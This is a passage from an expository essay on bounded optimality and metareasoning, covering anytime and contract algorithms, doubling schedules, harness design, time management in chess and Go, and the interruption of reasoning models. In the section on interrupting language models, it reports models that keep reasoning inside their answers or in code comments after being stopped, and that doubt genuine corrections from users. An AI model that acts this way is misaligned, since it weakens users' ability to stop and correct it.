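The designer doesn't have to know the procedures' qualities at the start, because a learning program can estimate them from examples. Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on how much this loses. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε<sub>q</sub> of the truth, then with high probability the resulting program falls short of the best by at most

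ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>.

For example, if the errors are 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The proof assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples.

### The best program may choose for itself

A defender of self-direction can accept bounded optimality and still keep the strong claim. The theorems are about fixed lists of procedures, but the definition covers every program the machine can run, including those with a metalevel controller. If one of these achieves the best average result even after accounting for the time it spends deliberating, the designer should install it. Russell and Subramanian themselves suggest studying search programs that apply a metalevel decision procedure at every step.

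The designer still has to decide how much of the controller's work to leave until run time. *Compilation* means converting a slow calculation into a faster one that gives the same or nearly the same results. In Furcy's (1999) summary of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, an uncompiled system works out the expected utility of its options from general knowledge, while a fully compiled one maps its observations directly to actions. A system can also combine the two, using a rough rule for a quick default and a more precise rule to override it if there is time. Russell and Wefald's main claim is that a bounded-optimal agent needs both compiled and uncompiled methods, at the object level and at the metalevel.

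In the earlier choice between two routes to the airport, where each simulation of route B has a cost of 0.01, the designer can compile the optimal policy in advance by working backwards from the largest number of simulations that could ever be worthwhile. The policy fits in one sentence: stop as soon as successes and failures differ by two, or after five simulations, and recommend B if successes are ahead.

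A planner that follows this rule only has to count, and it does exactly as well as one that calculates the value of every simulation. Its computation depends on the input, since it runs two simulations on some trips and five on others, but it does no runtime metareasoning. The designer still needed the theory of the value of computation to find the rule.

For larger problems, designers can train a controller on simulated examples, as Callaway and colleagues did. They note evidence that people also avoid the difficulty of metareasoning by learning from experience which ways of thinking work well. However, designers can rarely tell what rule a trained controller follows. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) addresses this by training a second, readable policy to imitate the controller.

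Compilation also needs memory. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Computers can solve it from any position in 20 moves or fewer, but the solutions fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, with methods that fit in a short booklet. By the definition of bounded optimality, which program is better depends on the machine that has to store it.

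A designer who wants to replace a multi-step procedure with one quick answer can't assume that training will achieve it. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a language model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation. Reproducing that computation inside the model could require a larger model or more reasoning steps.

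### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists apply much the same standard to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths ask which of the mental strategies the brain can carry out best balances the utility of its results against the time and effort it takes. The brain takes the place of the machine in Russell and Subramanian's formula, and evolution and learning take the place of the designer. Quick habits of thought that look irrational can be the best available once the effort of thinking is taken into account. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some proposals for AI safety have adopted the idea, because AI systems must serve people whose reasoning is limited.

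This research separates two kinds of optimization that tend to be confused in the dispute over whether the designer or the tool should choose the computations. *Monitor-Generate-Verify* (2025) describes metareasoning as optimizing the use of time and effort within a task, and *metalearning* as optimizing what a system learns across tasks. Griffiths describes metalearning as an outer loop that adjusts a learner's starting assumptions so that an inner loop needs less data, which is roughly how evolution prepares an animal to learn during its life. A designer who trains a metalevel controller works in the outer loop, and the controller then works in the inner one. The two positions differ only in how much they leave to the inner loop.

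The best subgoals for a person may not be the best for a computer. Griffiths argues that people break problems into subgoals because a brain has a fixed amount of computing power, and that a machine with enough power could plan all the way to the final goal. The bounded-optimal program may also change when a company buys a faster machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets it if, on sufficiently complex problems, its worst case on a machine faster by some constant factor is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. They use this standard to construct a program for unknown deadlines.

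### Designing programs around language models

In 2026, researchers who design harnesses are solving nearly the same problem as Russell and Subramanian's designer. *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the best harness for a fixed model as the one with the highest expected score over a range of tasks. The model corresponds to the machine, the harness to the program and the range of tasks to the environment. The paper's formula differs in that it doesn't account for the computation used, although its tests on software problems stopped each attempt after 40 steps or three dollars.

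Zhang and colleagues then tested whether one harness should serve every task. They started with a harness that an automatic search had optimized for the whole range of tasks. They used the search's records to compile a playbook of changes that had helped or failed, then trained a small language model to read each new task and adjust the harness once before work began. The systems in these tests are agents, since they edit files and run commands, but a tool's designer faces the same choice.

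| Tasks and model | Solved with one harness | Solved with adjusted harness | Cost per task, one harness | Cost per task, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith-MR, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 64.0% | $0.151 | $0.136 |
| SWE-smith-MR, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70.7% | 88.0% | $0.310 | $0.046 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 59.3% | $0.153 | $0.179 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.4% | 54.4% | $0.470 | $0.331 |
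| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5% | 55.5% | $1.56 | $1.38 |

The first four rows cover software problems, and the last covers long command-line tasks. Adjusting the harness helped in every row, though the small gain in the third could be due to chance. It usually cut costs too. The costs for the software problems leave out the original search, the training and the call to the small model, so the full saving is smaller than the table shows.

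In further tests on the tasks in the first row, the small model needed both the playbook and training to gain from adjusting the harness. Its success rate was 64.0% with both, 50.0% with the playbook alone, and 49.3% with training alone. With neither, it was 51.3%, about the same as with no adjustment. Choosing a program for each task was valuable, but this model could do it well only after its designers had done a lot of preparation. A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 61.3% with the playbook and no training, so a more capable system may need less preparation.

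Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, ask how much of a task the designer should specify. A detailed plan keeps the system on course, but each prescribed stage can also go wrong. In their model, the designer should add a stage only if it reduces the risk in the remaining work by more than the risk it adds.

Suppose a task has four stages, and the system completes each stage that the designer prescribes 90% of the time. Left to itself, it completes all four stages 60% of the time, the last three 75%, the last two 90% and the last one 96%. The system then succeeds 60% of the time with no plan, 66% with a full plan and 73% with a plan for only the first two stages. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues also found that some partial plans beat complete ones on real command-line tasks.

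Finding a good harness takes a lot of computation too. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes the work as still largely manual, and an automatic search has to run whole tasks to evaluate each candidate. To save effort, *HarnessFlow* uses a form of tree search to decide which designs to test further. The designer thus also has a metalevel problem, but can spread the computation spent solving it over every later use of the harness.

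### Inputs the designer did not foresee

Bounded optimality is always relative to the situations the designer expected. If the designer gives a situation a probability of zero, it has no effect on which program counts as best, so the best program may do anything there. The case for leaving more to the tool is strongest in such situations, but calculating the value of computation at run time helps in only some of them.

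The rule for the airport trip assumes that each simulation lowers the chance of catching the flight by one percentage point. If a driver is in such a hurry that each one lowers it by five, the rule still runs 2.8 simulations on average, and the driver's chance of success is 0.465. That is worse than picking either route at once, which gives 0.5. A planner that recalculated using the five-point figure would run one simulation and average 0.533. The designer could match this by storing a separate rule for each level of urgency, but only after realizing that urgency varies. Either planner would also need information from the driver about how urgent the trip is.

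Suppose route B crosses a bridge that closed this morning, and the simulator can't represent a closed bridge. The planner that recalculates uses the same simulator as the one with the stored rule, so both may confidently recommend B. Runtime metareasoning can handle unexpected combinations of things the tool's model includes, but it doesn't protect against facts the model leaves out.

Learned controllers have a similar weakness, and most tests don't reveal it. For the software problems, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on new problems from the same collections of code they had used for training. They leave to future work the question of whether the adjustments carry over to other kinds of task. Russell and Subramanian consider the assumption of an unchanging environment too restrictive. They add that a learning system may alter the problems it meets later, and that a small program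 in a changing world may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

A designer can prepare for surprises without predicting each one. Russell and Subramanian's best sequence for the mail sorter performed almost as well when arrival times became more variable, because it always had a quick reading to fall back on. For this reason, they suggest giving systems a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

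How much a designer has to foresee also depends on how soon they can correct the program. Griffiths notes that space probes share many human limitations, since they have little power and can exchange data with Earth only slowly and in small amounts. A probe that encounters something new may have to decide for itself how to use its computing time. The company that runs an online route planner, however, can see within hours that drivers are rejecting its advice and can install a new rule the same day.

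## Could the user decide when to stop instead?

The driver can end the planner's search by pressing "go" when waiting no longer seems worthwhile. Neither the designer nor the tool then needs an estimate of how much a minute matters on this trip. But the planner must have a usable route ready whenever the driver presses the button, which many algorithms can't guarantee.

A user can interrupt an *anytime algorithm* at any moment and get its best answer so far. A *contract algorithm* must be given its running time in advance, and may return nothing useful if the user stops it earlier.

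Chess engines are a familiar example of the anytime kind. The engine searches one move ahead and displays the best move it found, then searches two moves ahead, then three, updating the display after each search. A player can stop it whenever they like and use the move on the screen. If the engine started by searching twenty moves ahead, it might have nothing reliable to show until that search finished, and its designer would have to guess how long the player was willing to wait.

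Russell and Subramanian cite this gradual deepening as a simple form of metareasoning. They trace the general idea to Horvitz, who described "flexible" algorithms in 1987, and to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who wrote about anytime algorithms in 1988. By 1996, when Zilberstein published the survey *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, researchers were working on how to control systems that combine several such algorithms.

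A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer after each amount of time. The newspaper company in the earlier example knew the exact profile for each city. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that nobody can predict performance on a single input perfectly, so designers usually average over many past inputs. A program can refine this average using features of the input or its results so far. Without these adjustments, a profile gives what ten more seconds would achieve on a typical trip, which may not help much on the current trip.

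### Doubling the running time

*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) says that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain. A designer can turn one into an anytime algorithm by running it repeatedly with increasing time limits and keeping the latest finished result. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on.

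The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the program has used the time but has no result from it.

| Length of current run | Time when it would end | Last finished run | Elapsed time ÷ last finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3.00 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2 s | 3.50 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 16 s | 31 s | 8 s | 3.88 |
| 32 s | 63 s | 16 s | 3.94 |

In general, a run of length 2<sup>k</sup> ends at 2<sup>k+1</sup> − 1, and just before then the last finished run is the one that took 2<sup>k−1</sup>. The ratio of the time waited to the length of that finished run approaches 4 − 1/2<sup>k−1</sup>, which is always less than 4. So after the first second, the user always gets the result of a run at least a quarter as long as the time they waited. If a longer run never gives a worse answer, then on a machine four times faster the result is at least as good as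 the one the contract algorithm would have produced on the original machine if it had known the deadline.

How much quality the user loses depends on the performance profile. In the formula Russell and Subramanian assumed for their mail sorter, each extra second removes 59% of the remaining errors. A network that runs for one second reads 59% of postcodes correctly, and one that runs for four seconds reads 97%. Cutting the time from sixteen seconds to four lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points.

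The worst-case factor of four is called the *acceleration ratio*, and no schedule on a single processor can improve on it. If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches

*b*<sup>2</sup> / (*b* − 1).

This is 4.5 for *b* = 1.5, 4 for *b* = 2, and 4.5 again for *b* = 3. When the runs grow slowly, the program spends too much time on short runs that later ones replace. When they grow quickly, a user may interrupt a very long run and get only the result of a much shorter one. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that irregular schedules can't beat four either. Under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve four, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

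A chess engine can't choose *b* freely, because *b* depends on how much longer each extra move of depth takes. If each extra move took six times as long as the one before, the ratio would be 7.2. The actual loss is smaller when the engine can reuse results from one search to speed up the next.

More processors also help. For *m* processors, Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best possible ratio is

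(*m* + 1)<sup>(*m*+1)/*m*</sup> / *m*,

which is about 2.6 for two processors, 1.9 for four and 1.4 for ten. Buying a second processor is therefore less effective than buying one that is twice as fast, which would reduce the factor from 4 to 2.

*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes the acceleration ratio as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions. A designer who can predict when users will stop can do better without new hardware. The designer can scale the run lengths, rather than starting at one second, so that a run finishes just before the predicted stop. If most drivers give up after about 20 seconds, the planner can do a few very short runs, then runs of 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds, completing the last just before 20 seconds. The driver then gets the result of a 10-second run, half as long as advance knowledge of the stopping time would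 have allowed. A driver who gives up slightly earlier gets a 5-second result, so the designer should probably leave a margin.

### A program for any kind of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian use the doubling schedule to build a *universal program*. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of one second, the best for two seconds, the best for four, and so on, and joins them in that order. In their simple model, the universal program running on a machine four times faster has, at every moment, a result at least as good as that of a program designed for one particular kind of time pressure on the original machine. When they tested this on the simulated mail sorter, the universal program with the faster machine handled more letters, and read them more accurately, at every arrival rate.

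Without the faster machine, this flexibility can lose a lot of value. Given the earlier procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds, the universal program runs the shortest twice and then the longest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, this sequence is worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence designed for that deadline.

The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, the program can run until it receives a signal that the deadline has arrived, such as a user pressing a button. But if there is no deadline and each second of delay lowers the result's value by a fixed amount, the right time to stop depends on that amount, which the program isn't given. Russell and Subramanian show that it can still stop well if somebody gives it an *aspiration level*, the quality at which a program designed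 for that rate of loss would have acted. It then stops at the first result that reaches this level.

Aspiration levels come from Simon's satisficing, but here the user has to calculate the level. That requires knowing how much waiting reduces an answer's value and how quickly the answers improve, and a user who knows both has done most of the metareasoning themselves.

### What a stop button leaves undecided

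A stop button works well when the user knows something the designer didn't foresee. In the airport example, a driver in more of a hurry than the designer assumed could end the search after one simulation and do as well as a planner that recalculated with the correct value for the driver's time. The driver wouldn't have to express the hurry as a number, and could change their mind halfway through.

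However, the button controls only how long the tool computes. The tool, or a rule its designer wrote, still has to determine which computation comes next, and not knowing when the user will stop can make that choice harder. For example, the robot at the gap in the floor should start with a different test if it has time for two than if it has time for only one. If the user might stop it after either one or two tests, the robot needs to estimate how likely each is before choosing the first test.

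Combining several algorithms raises a similar problem. A planner may have to divide its time between forecasting traffic and searching for routes, and a driver who can only stop the whole program can't control that division. Zilberstein and Russell found an efficient method for dividing a known total time when the parts form a simple tree. The doubling schedule then makes the combined system interruptible. But the designer or the tool has to calculate the division, since doing so requires the performance profile of every part.

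The user also may not know what further computation is worth. The screen shows a 41-minute route, but not the chance that another second of search would find a 38-minute one. The planner could estimate that chance, display it, and let the driver decide whether to continue, which would fit Karnofsky's idea of a tool that summarizes its calculations for the user. The planner would then be doing all of the runtime metareasoning except deciding when to stop.

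Watching the search takes attention as well. Suppose a better route would save the driver 5 minutes, and each minute of search has an even chance of finding it if the planner hasn't already. If the driver never looks at the screen, the best plan is to let the planner run for two minutes, which saves 3.75 minutes on average and uses 2, for a net gain of 1.75. If the driver looks after every minute and stops once the better route appears, the search takes two minutes on average and always finds it, for a net gain of 3. But the driver also looks twice on average, so if each look is as much of a burden as 37.5 seconds of waiting, watching the search is no better than letting it run for two minutes.

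A glance at a phone takes much less than that, so a driver can easily supervise one search. Supervision becomes a burden when a company runs thousands of searches, when the user is doing something else, or when judging the current answer takes several minutes.

A stop button also doesn't help decide when to start. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) considers systems that receive their input gradually, such as an assistant listening to someone speak. In an invented example, four pieces of text arrive one second apart, the question comes after four seconds, and the answer is due half a second later. A system that waits for the question does 1.25 seconds of work but answers 0.75 seconds late. A system that indexes each piece as it arrives answers on time but does 3.25 seconds of work. The system has to choose between these approaches before the user asks the question.

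### Letting a monitor watch

If monitoring an algorithm takes too much of the user's attention, a program can do it instead. In *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms*, Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein (2001) assign a penalty to each check on an algorithm's progress. They use records of earlier runs to estimate how likely the answer is to improve from its present quality in a given time, then calculate a policy in advance by working backwards from the latest useful moment. For each combination of quality and elapsed time, the policy specifies how much longer to run and whether to check again afterwards or stop.

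If checks take no time, such a monitor can check constantly. As checks take longer, it makes fewer of them, and at some point it does best to fix the running time at the start. In the example of the five-minute saving, the monitor would check every minute if a check takes less than 37.5 seconds, and otherwise run for two minutes without checking.

Justin Svegliato, Kyle Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, describe a monitor that works without records of earlier runs. It fits a curve to the current run's progress, extends the curve to predict further improvement, and stops the algorithm when that improvement no longer justifies the time. This suits inputs unlike any the designer has seen, but the curve can't predict a sudden improvement after a long stall.

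With either kind of monitor, the tool again decides for itself when its answer is good enough to stop. The user or the designer still specifies how much delay matters, and the tool has to measure the quality of its answer while it works. A route planner can do this by comparing travel times, but a language model often has no way to check whether its current answer is right.

### Interrupting a language model

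Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a limit on *tokens* (words or parts of words) ends the response early, there may be no answer at all, as with a contract algorithm. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore predicts, for each limit, the probabilities that the model will have finished with a right answer, finished with a wrong one, or not finished. Together these probabilities amount to a performance profile for a particular question.

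Software can make such a model interruptible by inserting a marker that ends the reasoning and prompts the model to answer at once. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems with five families of models whose weights are public. They cut off the reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its full length. In most cases accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms.

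But the models often didn't stop when interrupted. When cut off early on hard problems, some kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, they sometimes did this in code comments. A user who pressed stop would still have to wait, and a test that counted only the tokens before the cut would underestimate the computation used.

Asking the model to hurry was also unreliable. It made little difference to accuracy on easy problems, but on hard ones accuracy fell by up to 30%, mostly because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. When Wu and colleagues supplied a correction to the problem partway through, accuracy fell by up to 60%, and the models' reasoning often expressed doubt that the correction was genuine. Adding a short statement, written as if by the model, that the correction came from the user solved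 this on the easier mathematics problems but not on the hardest ones or in programming. The trouble with corrections weakens the case for user control, which rests largely on the user having information that the tool lacks. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the full test on closed commercial models because their interfaces didn't allow interruptions during reasoning.

Models can also lose good answers. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, use an *Anytime Index*, based on the area under a curve of quality against tokens, to measure how quickly answers improve. They raised the index by showing models pairs of good and bad reasoning of the same length. The average over trip planning, mathematics and science questions rose from 47.6 to 51.6 for Grok-3 and from 54.7 to 65.8 for GPT-oss-120B.

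The index uses the best score reached so far at each point, so it hides any later decline. Without the examples, GPT-oss-120B averaged 44% on competition mathematics across all token limits, but scored only 32% at the largest one. A true anytime algorithm would have kept its earlier, better answers. A model can't do that if it can't identify which of its answers is right, so a user who waits longer may get a worse answer.

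### Training for interruption

Most training rewards a reasoning model only for the answer at the end of its reasoning. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, instead cut the reasoning at several lengths during training and reward the model for a right answer at each. If *P*<sub>j</sub> is the probability of a limit of *b*<sub>j</sub> tokens and *r*(*b*<sub>j</sub>) is the reward for the answer given at that point, training maximizes the expected value of

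Σ<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>j</sub> *r*(*b*<sub>j</sub>).

The probabilities are the designer's guess about when users will interrupt. If they are equal, the sum corresponds to the area under the performance profile. The table shows accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average over 32 limits | At the full 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
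| Standard method, rewards the final answer | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, rewards reasoning at the full length only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, rewards reasoning at all lengths equally | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Preparing the model for interruptions did not reduce its accuracy when it could use all 8,000 tokens. However, 1.9 of the 3 points gained in the average over the standard method did not depend on rewarding early progress in the reasoning. The version in the third row, which also practised answering from unfinished reasoning and used a more stable training procedure, gained them without that reward.

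*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) takes a simpler approach. A copy of the model reasons in full and answers. The model is then trained to give the same answer from only the beginning of that reasoning, cut at a random point. This training doesn't require checking whether the answer is right. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, trained separately for each test on similar questions.

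| Token limit | School mathematics (GSM8K), before → after | Harder mathematics (Dolci), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3% → 63.5% | 9.3% → 11.8% |
| 512 | 83.2% → 92.1% | 11.5% → 15.5% |
| 2,048 | 93.6% → 93.8% | 17.2% → 19.9% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% → 93.6% | 34.2% → 24.2% |

For a user who wants quick answers to easy questions, this is a large improvement. On the harder questions, a user willing to wait lost ten percentage points, perhaps because the trained models tend to reason for less time even when nobody interrupts them. The loss isn't inevitable, because the version trained on school mathematics reached 39.3% on the harder questions at the largest limit. But that version did worse than the original model on another test, so a designer would have to check the effect at every length users might choose.

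Qi and colleagues point out that someone other than the user could interrupt the model. An online service with too many requests could cut the reasoning short on some of them, then let its models reason for longer when demand falls. Users might never know that their answers came from less reasoning than usual.

Some recent systems leave the stopping decision to the model or to a controller that monitors it. *Settle* (2026) describes a model trained to stop reasoning once its answer no longer changes. The training examples come from finished reasoning, so the later answers are already known. In one case the model answered 107, changed to 106 and later returned to 107, so the first 107 didn't count as settled even though it was correct. A user watching the same reasoning as it happened wouldn't have known the later answers and might have stopped at 106.

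*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tests a controller that can accept an intermediate answer and cancel the rest of the reasoning. On 768 questions, the controller reduced the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, while the number of right answers fell from 654 to 652. It stopped early on 369 questions and accepted a wrong answer on 25 of them, but 23 of those answers would still have been wrong if the model had continued. To save as much time, a user would have had to watch the model work on all 768 questions. A designer can still add a stop button for when the user can't wait as long as the controller would.

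## Why did few deployed systems estimate the value of computation before large language models?

Companies seldom publish the rules that control computation inside their products, so nobody can say exactly how rare runtime metareasoning was. Published work describes many experiments but few products. In 2015, Lin and colleagues reviewed earlier research on probabilistic inference, theorem proving, search and streams of problems, and found that all of it had made simplifications that avoided the full difficulty of metareasoning.

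Database systems are a partial exception. For decades, many have estimated how long each of several ways of answering a query would take, then run the one with the shortest estimate. But every method returns the same answer, so the system compares running times and doesn't estimate how much a computation would improve a decision. A clearer exception was a Windows Vista feature that grew out of Eric Horvitz's research at Microsoft.

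### Working before the question arrives

Most of the theory concerns a program that already has a problem to solve. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, asked what a computer should do while it waits for one. Computers were idle for long periods and overloaded in short bursts, so work done in the idle periods could shorten later delays. *Continual computation* means using idle time on problems that are likely to come up. Its expected value is

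Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*(*I*<sub>i</sub>) × EVC(*I*<sub>i</sub>, *t*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*(*I*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that problem *I*<sub>i</sub> comes next and EVC is the expected value of spending *t*<sub>i</sub> seconds of idle time on it.

Finding the best way to divide idle time is intractable in general, but Horvitz proved that a simple rule is optimal when the aim is to minimize the expected delay. The program should work on the most likely problem until that problem is solved, then on the next most likely, however long each one takes. A second of work on a problem with probability 0.6 saves 0.6 seconds on average, and a second on a less likely problem saves less.

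Suppose a driver will ask a route planner for the office with probability 0.6, the school with probability 0.3 and the airport with probability 0.1. Each search takes four seconds, and the planner has six idle seconds before the request. If it follows the rule and starts with the most likely destination, it finishes the office route and half of the school route, which cuts the expected wait from four seconds to one. Dividing the time equally would leave an expected wait of two seconds. If each second of delay matters three times as much on the school route, the planner should start with the school, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.6.

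To minimize delay, the program only needs to rank the problems by likelihood, which doesn't require exact probabilities or a performance profile. Horvitz used the value of computation to derive this rule, but a program can follow it without calculating that value.

The paper's own applications were illustrative. In one, a diagnostic program works ahead while its user carries out a test. In another, Horvitz used 95,000 moves between pages on the MSNBC news site to predict what readers would open next. Fetching about 15 pages in advance gave an even chance of already having the page the reader opened.

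SuperFetch, a Windows Vista feature, loaded applications into memory before the user opened them. Microsoft's *Windows PC Accelerators* (2006) presents it as a remedy for inconsistent response times, to which random disk reads contributed heavily. According to InformationWeek's *Microsoft Predicts The Future With Vista's SuperFetch*, Horvitz's group developed the algorithms that predicted which applications a user would open, based on the time of day and day of the week. SuperFetch chose what to load by combining these predictions with a model of how much users minded waiting. It therefore estimated expected benefit at run time, but the work it chose was copying data, not reasoning about a decision.

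### Managing the clock in chess and Go

Game-playing programs are much better documented. In many tournaments, each player has a fixed amount of time for the whole game and loses if it runs out, so a program must decide how long to spend on each move.

*Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Baier and Winands, 2015) traces research on how long a program should think about each move to a 1984 paper by Robert Hyatt. Hyatt observed that chess grandmasters play standard openings quickly and think longest just afterwards. He suggested that a program should search longer when its best move turns out to lose material. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a similar rule called "panic time", which gave it longer to think when a deeper search made a move look worse (KubeDojo, *Chapter 33*).

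Later chess programs also used hand-written rules. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, sets the time for each move using a formula with many fixed constants. In games without a set number of moves per period, it allots about 1.8% of the remaining time to the first move and 3.7% thirty moves later, before other adjustments. It never allots more than 80% of the available time to one move. NextChessMove's *Simplify time management a bit* records a change that made Stockfish move sooner if its choice had stayed the same for ten rounds of search. Leela Chess Zero's *PR1195* describes a rule that aims for a search tree of the same size at every move and no time left at the end. The engine's programmers note that this may not be the best target.

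Baier and Winands tested a range of such rules in five games. Their programs simulate many continuations of a game and then play the move they have tried most often. The most successful rule, STOP, ends the search when

(simulations left) × *p* < (tries of the leading move) − (tries of the runner-up).

If *p* is 1, the program stops only when the runner-up can no longer catch up. Further search can't change the move, so it has no value, and the program can detect this with a subtraction. A lower *p* reflects that the runner-up won't get all the remaining simulations. Suppose 400 simulations remain and the leader is 180 ahead. With *p* at 1, the program continues. With *p* at 0.4, the best setting found for Go, it stops, because 0.4 × 400 is 160, which is less than 180.

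The table shows how often their Go program beat a standard opponent on a 13-by-13 board, with about 30 seconds per game.

| Time rule | Games won |
|---|---|
| Remaining time divided by expected number of moves left | 25.5% |
| Same time for every move | 27.6% |
| As in the first row, but stops when the move can't change | 25.3% |
| Same stopping rule, with each search planned twice as long | 36.7% |
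| Stops when the move is unlikely to change, with each search planned 2.5 times as long | 39.1% |

When it spent equal time on every move, the program needed 49 seconds per game to win as often as it did in 30 seconds with the best rule. Stopping early did not help by itself, because the saved time accumulated at the end of the game, where it was less useful.

Baier and Winands also built a player that copied STOP's average time at each stage of the game but ignored what the search had found. It won 32.8% of its games. Slightly more than half of the improvement from 25.5% to 39.1% therefore came from a better schedule, which a designer could have set in advance. The rest came from reacting to the position. In Breakthrough, a simpler board game, copying the schedule gave no advantage, while the full rule won 58.2% of games against the basic one.

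In *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*, Huang, Coulom and Lin used hand-set rules for managing time to raise their program's success rate from 43.2% to 60%. Thinking during the opponent's turn, a form of continual computation, raised one version's success rate from 54.8% to 67.4%, although the opponent's slow play probably exaggerated the effect. Concentrating on the five or ten most likely replies did no better than searching as usual. When the program picked five replies, they included the opponent's actual move only 42% of the time.

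| System | What it estimated | How it used the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SuperFetch | Which applications the user would open, and how much waiting mattered | Calculated expected benefit at run time |
| Deep Blue | Whether a move looked worse at greater depth | Hand-set rule |
| Stockfish | Stage of the game, and whether its choice was stable | Hand-set formula, checked in test games |
| Leela Chess Zero | Moves remaining and search speed | Hand-set target for the size of the search |
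| Baier and Winands's Go program | Whether the runner-up could catch up | Hand-set rule, tuned in test games |

### Was estimating value too difficult?

One explanation for these hand-set rules is that calculating the value of computation takes too long. This is convincing for exact calculation. Lin and colleagues point out that setting up the metalevel problem may require running the planner until it finishes, and by then there is nothing left to decide. The theory also had gaps. As late as 2018, Sezener knew of no work on rational metareasoning that properly handled multi-step plans.

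But overhead doesn't explain why systems lacked rough estimates. STOP's check takes almost no time, and a designer could have compiled many value estimates into equally simple rules. Developers could still resist a small overhead. Horvitz told InformationWeek that the Vista developers were "cheapskates" about memory and processor time, and that they doubted the predictions. His group persuaded them by testing the predictions on records of real use that Microsoft had collected from hundreds of volunteers.

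Few companies had such records, so a second possible explanation is that designers lacked the performance profiles they needed. This may well be true of office software, but it is less plausible for games, because a program can play against itself as often as its programmers like. Game programmers used this data to tune simple rules. Baier and Winands, for example, used 1,000 such games to predict how many moves remained, and sometimes tried hundreds of settings for a single rule, playing 500 or 1,000 games with each.

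Developers may have kept simple rules because anything more complicated gained too little. NextChessMove's *Simplify time management* records how Stockfish's programmers replaced one adjustment with a simpler version. In 92,464 test games, the simpler version won 24,607 and lost 24,345. The programmers only needed it to be no worse. A controller that estimated the value of each search would have had to beat a well-tuned rule by enough to justify the extra code. The Othello and Go experiments don't show whether one could, because they compared value estimates with standard search methods, not with the best time rules.

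However, designers also ignored improvements that were easy to make. Althöfer (2015), in *Another interesting Baier paper*, told other Go programmers that two leading programs, CrazyStone and Zen, had used "trivial" time settings in recent matches. Althöfer thought better settings might add half a stone or more in playing strength. If strong programs lacked simple rules that worked, the absence of runtime metareasoning is only weak evidence that it would have failed.

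### Cheaper hardware and predictable delays

For decades, processors became faster and cheaper every year, so a company could often wait for better hardware instead of writing a controller. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, adapting likewise gained little when computation was almost free. SuperFetch also fits this explanation, because it addressed slow disks, which had improved much less than processors. When fast solid-state drives arrived, Microsoft turned SuperFetch off by default on Windows 7 computers that had them.

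Hardware explains less about games. A faster computer helps both players, so time on the clock stays valuable, yet the time rules remained simple.

Engineers may also have preferred programs with predictable running times. In a car's braking system, for example, a late answer can be worse than a rough one, and the designer has to guarantee a maximum delay. But a designer can combine metareasoning with predictability by letting a program adapt within a hard limit, as Stockfish's programmers did. Microsoft used value estimates to make response times more consistent. I have found no survey that asked engineers about this, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

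### Networks that did the same work for every input

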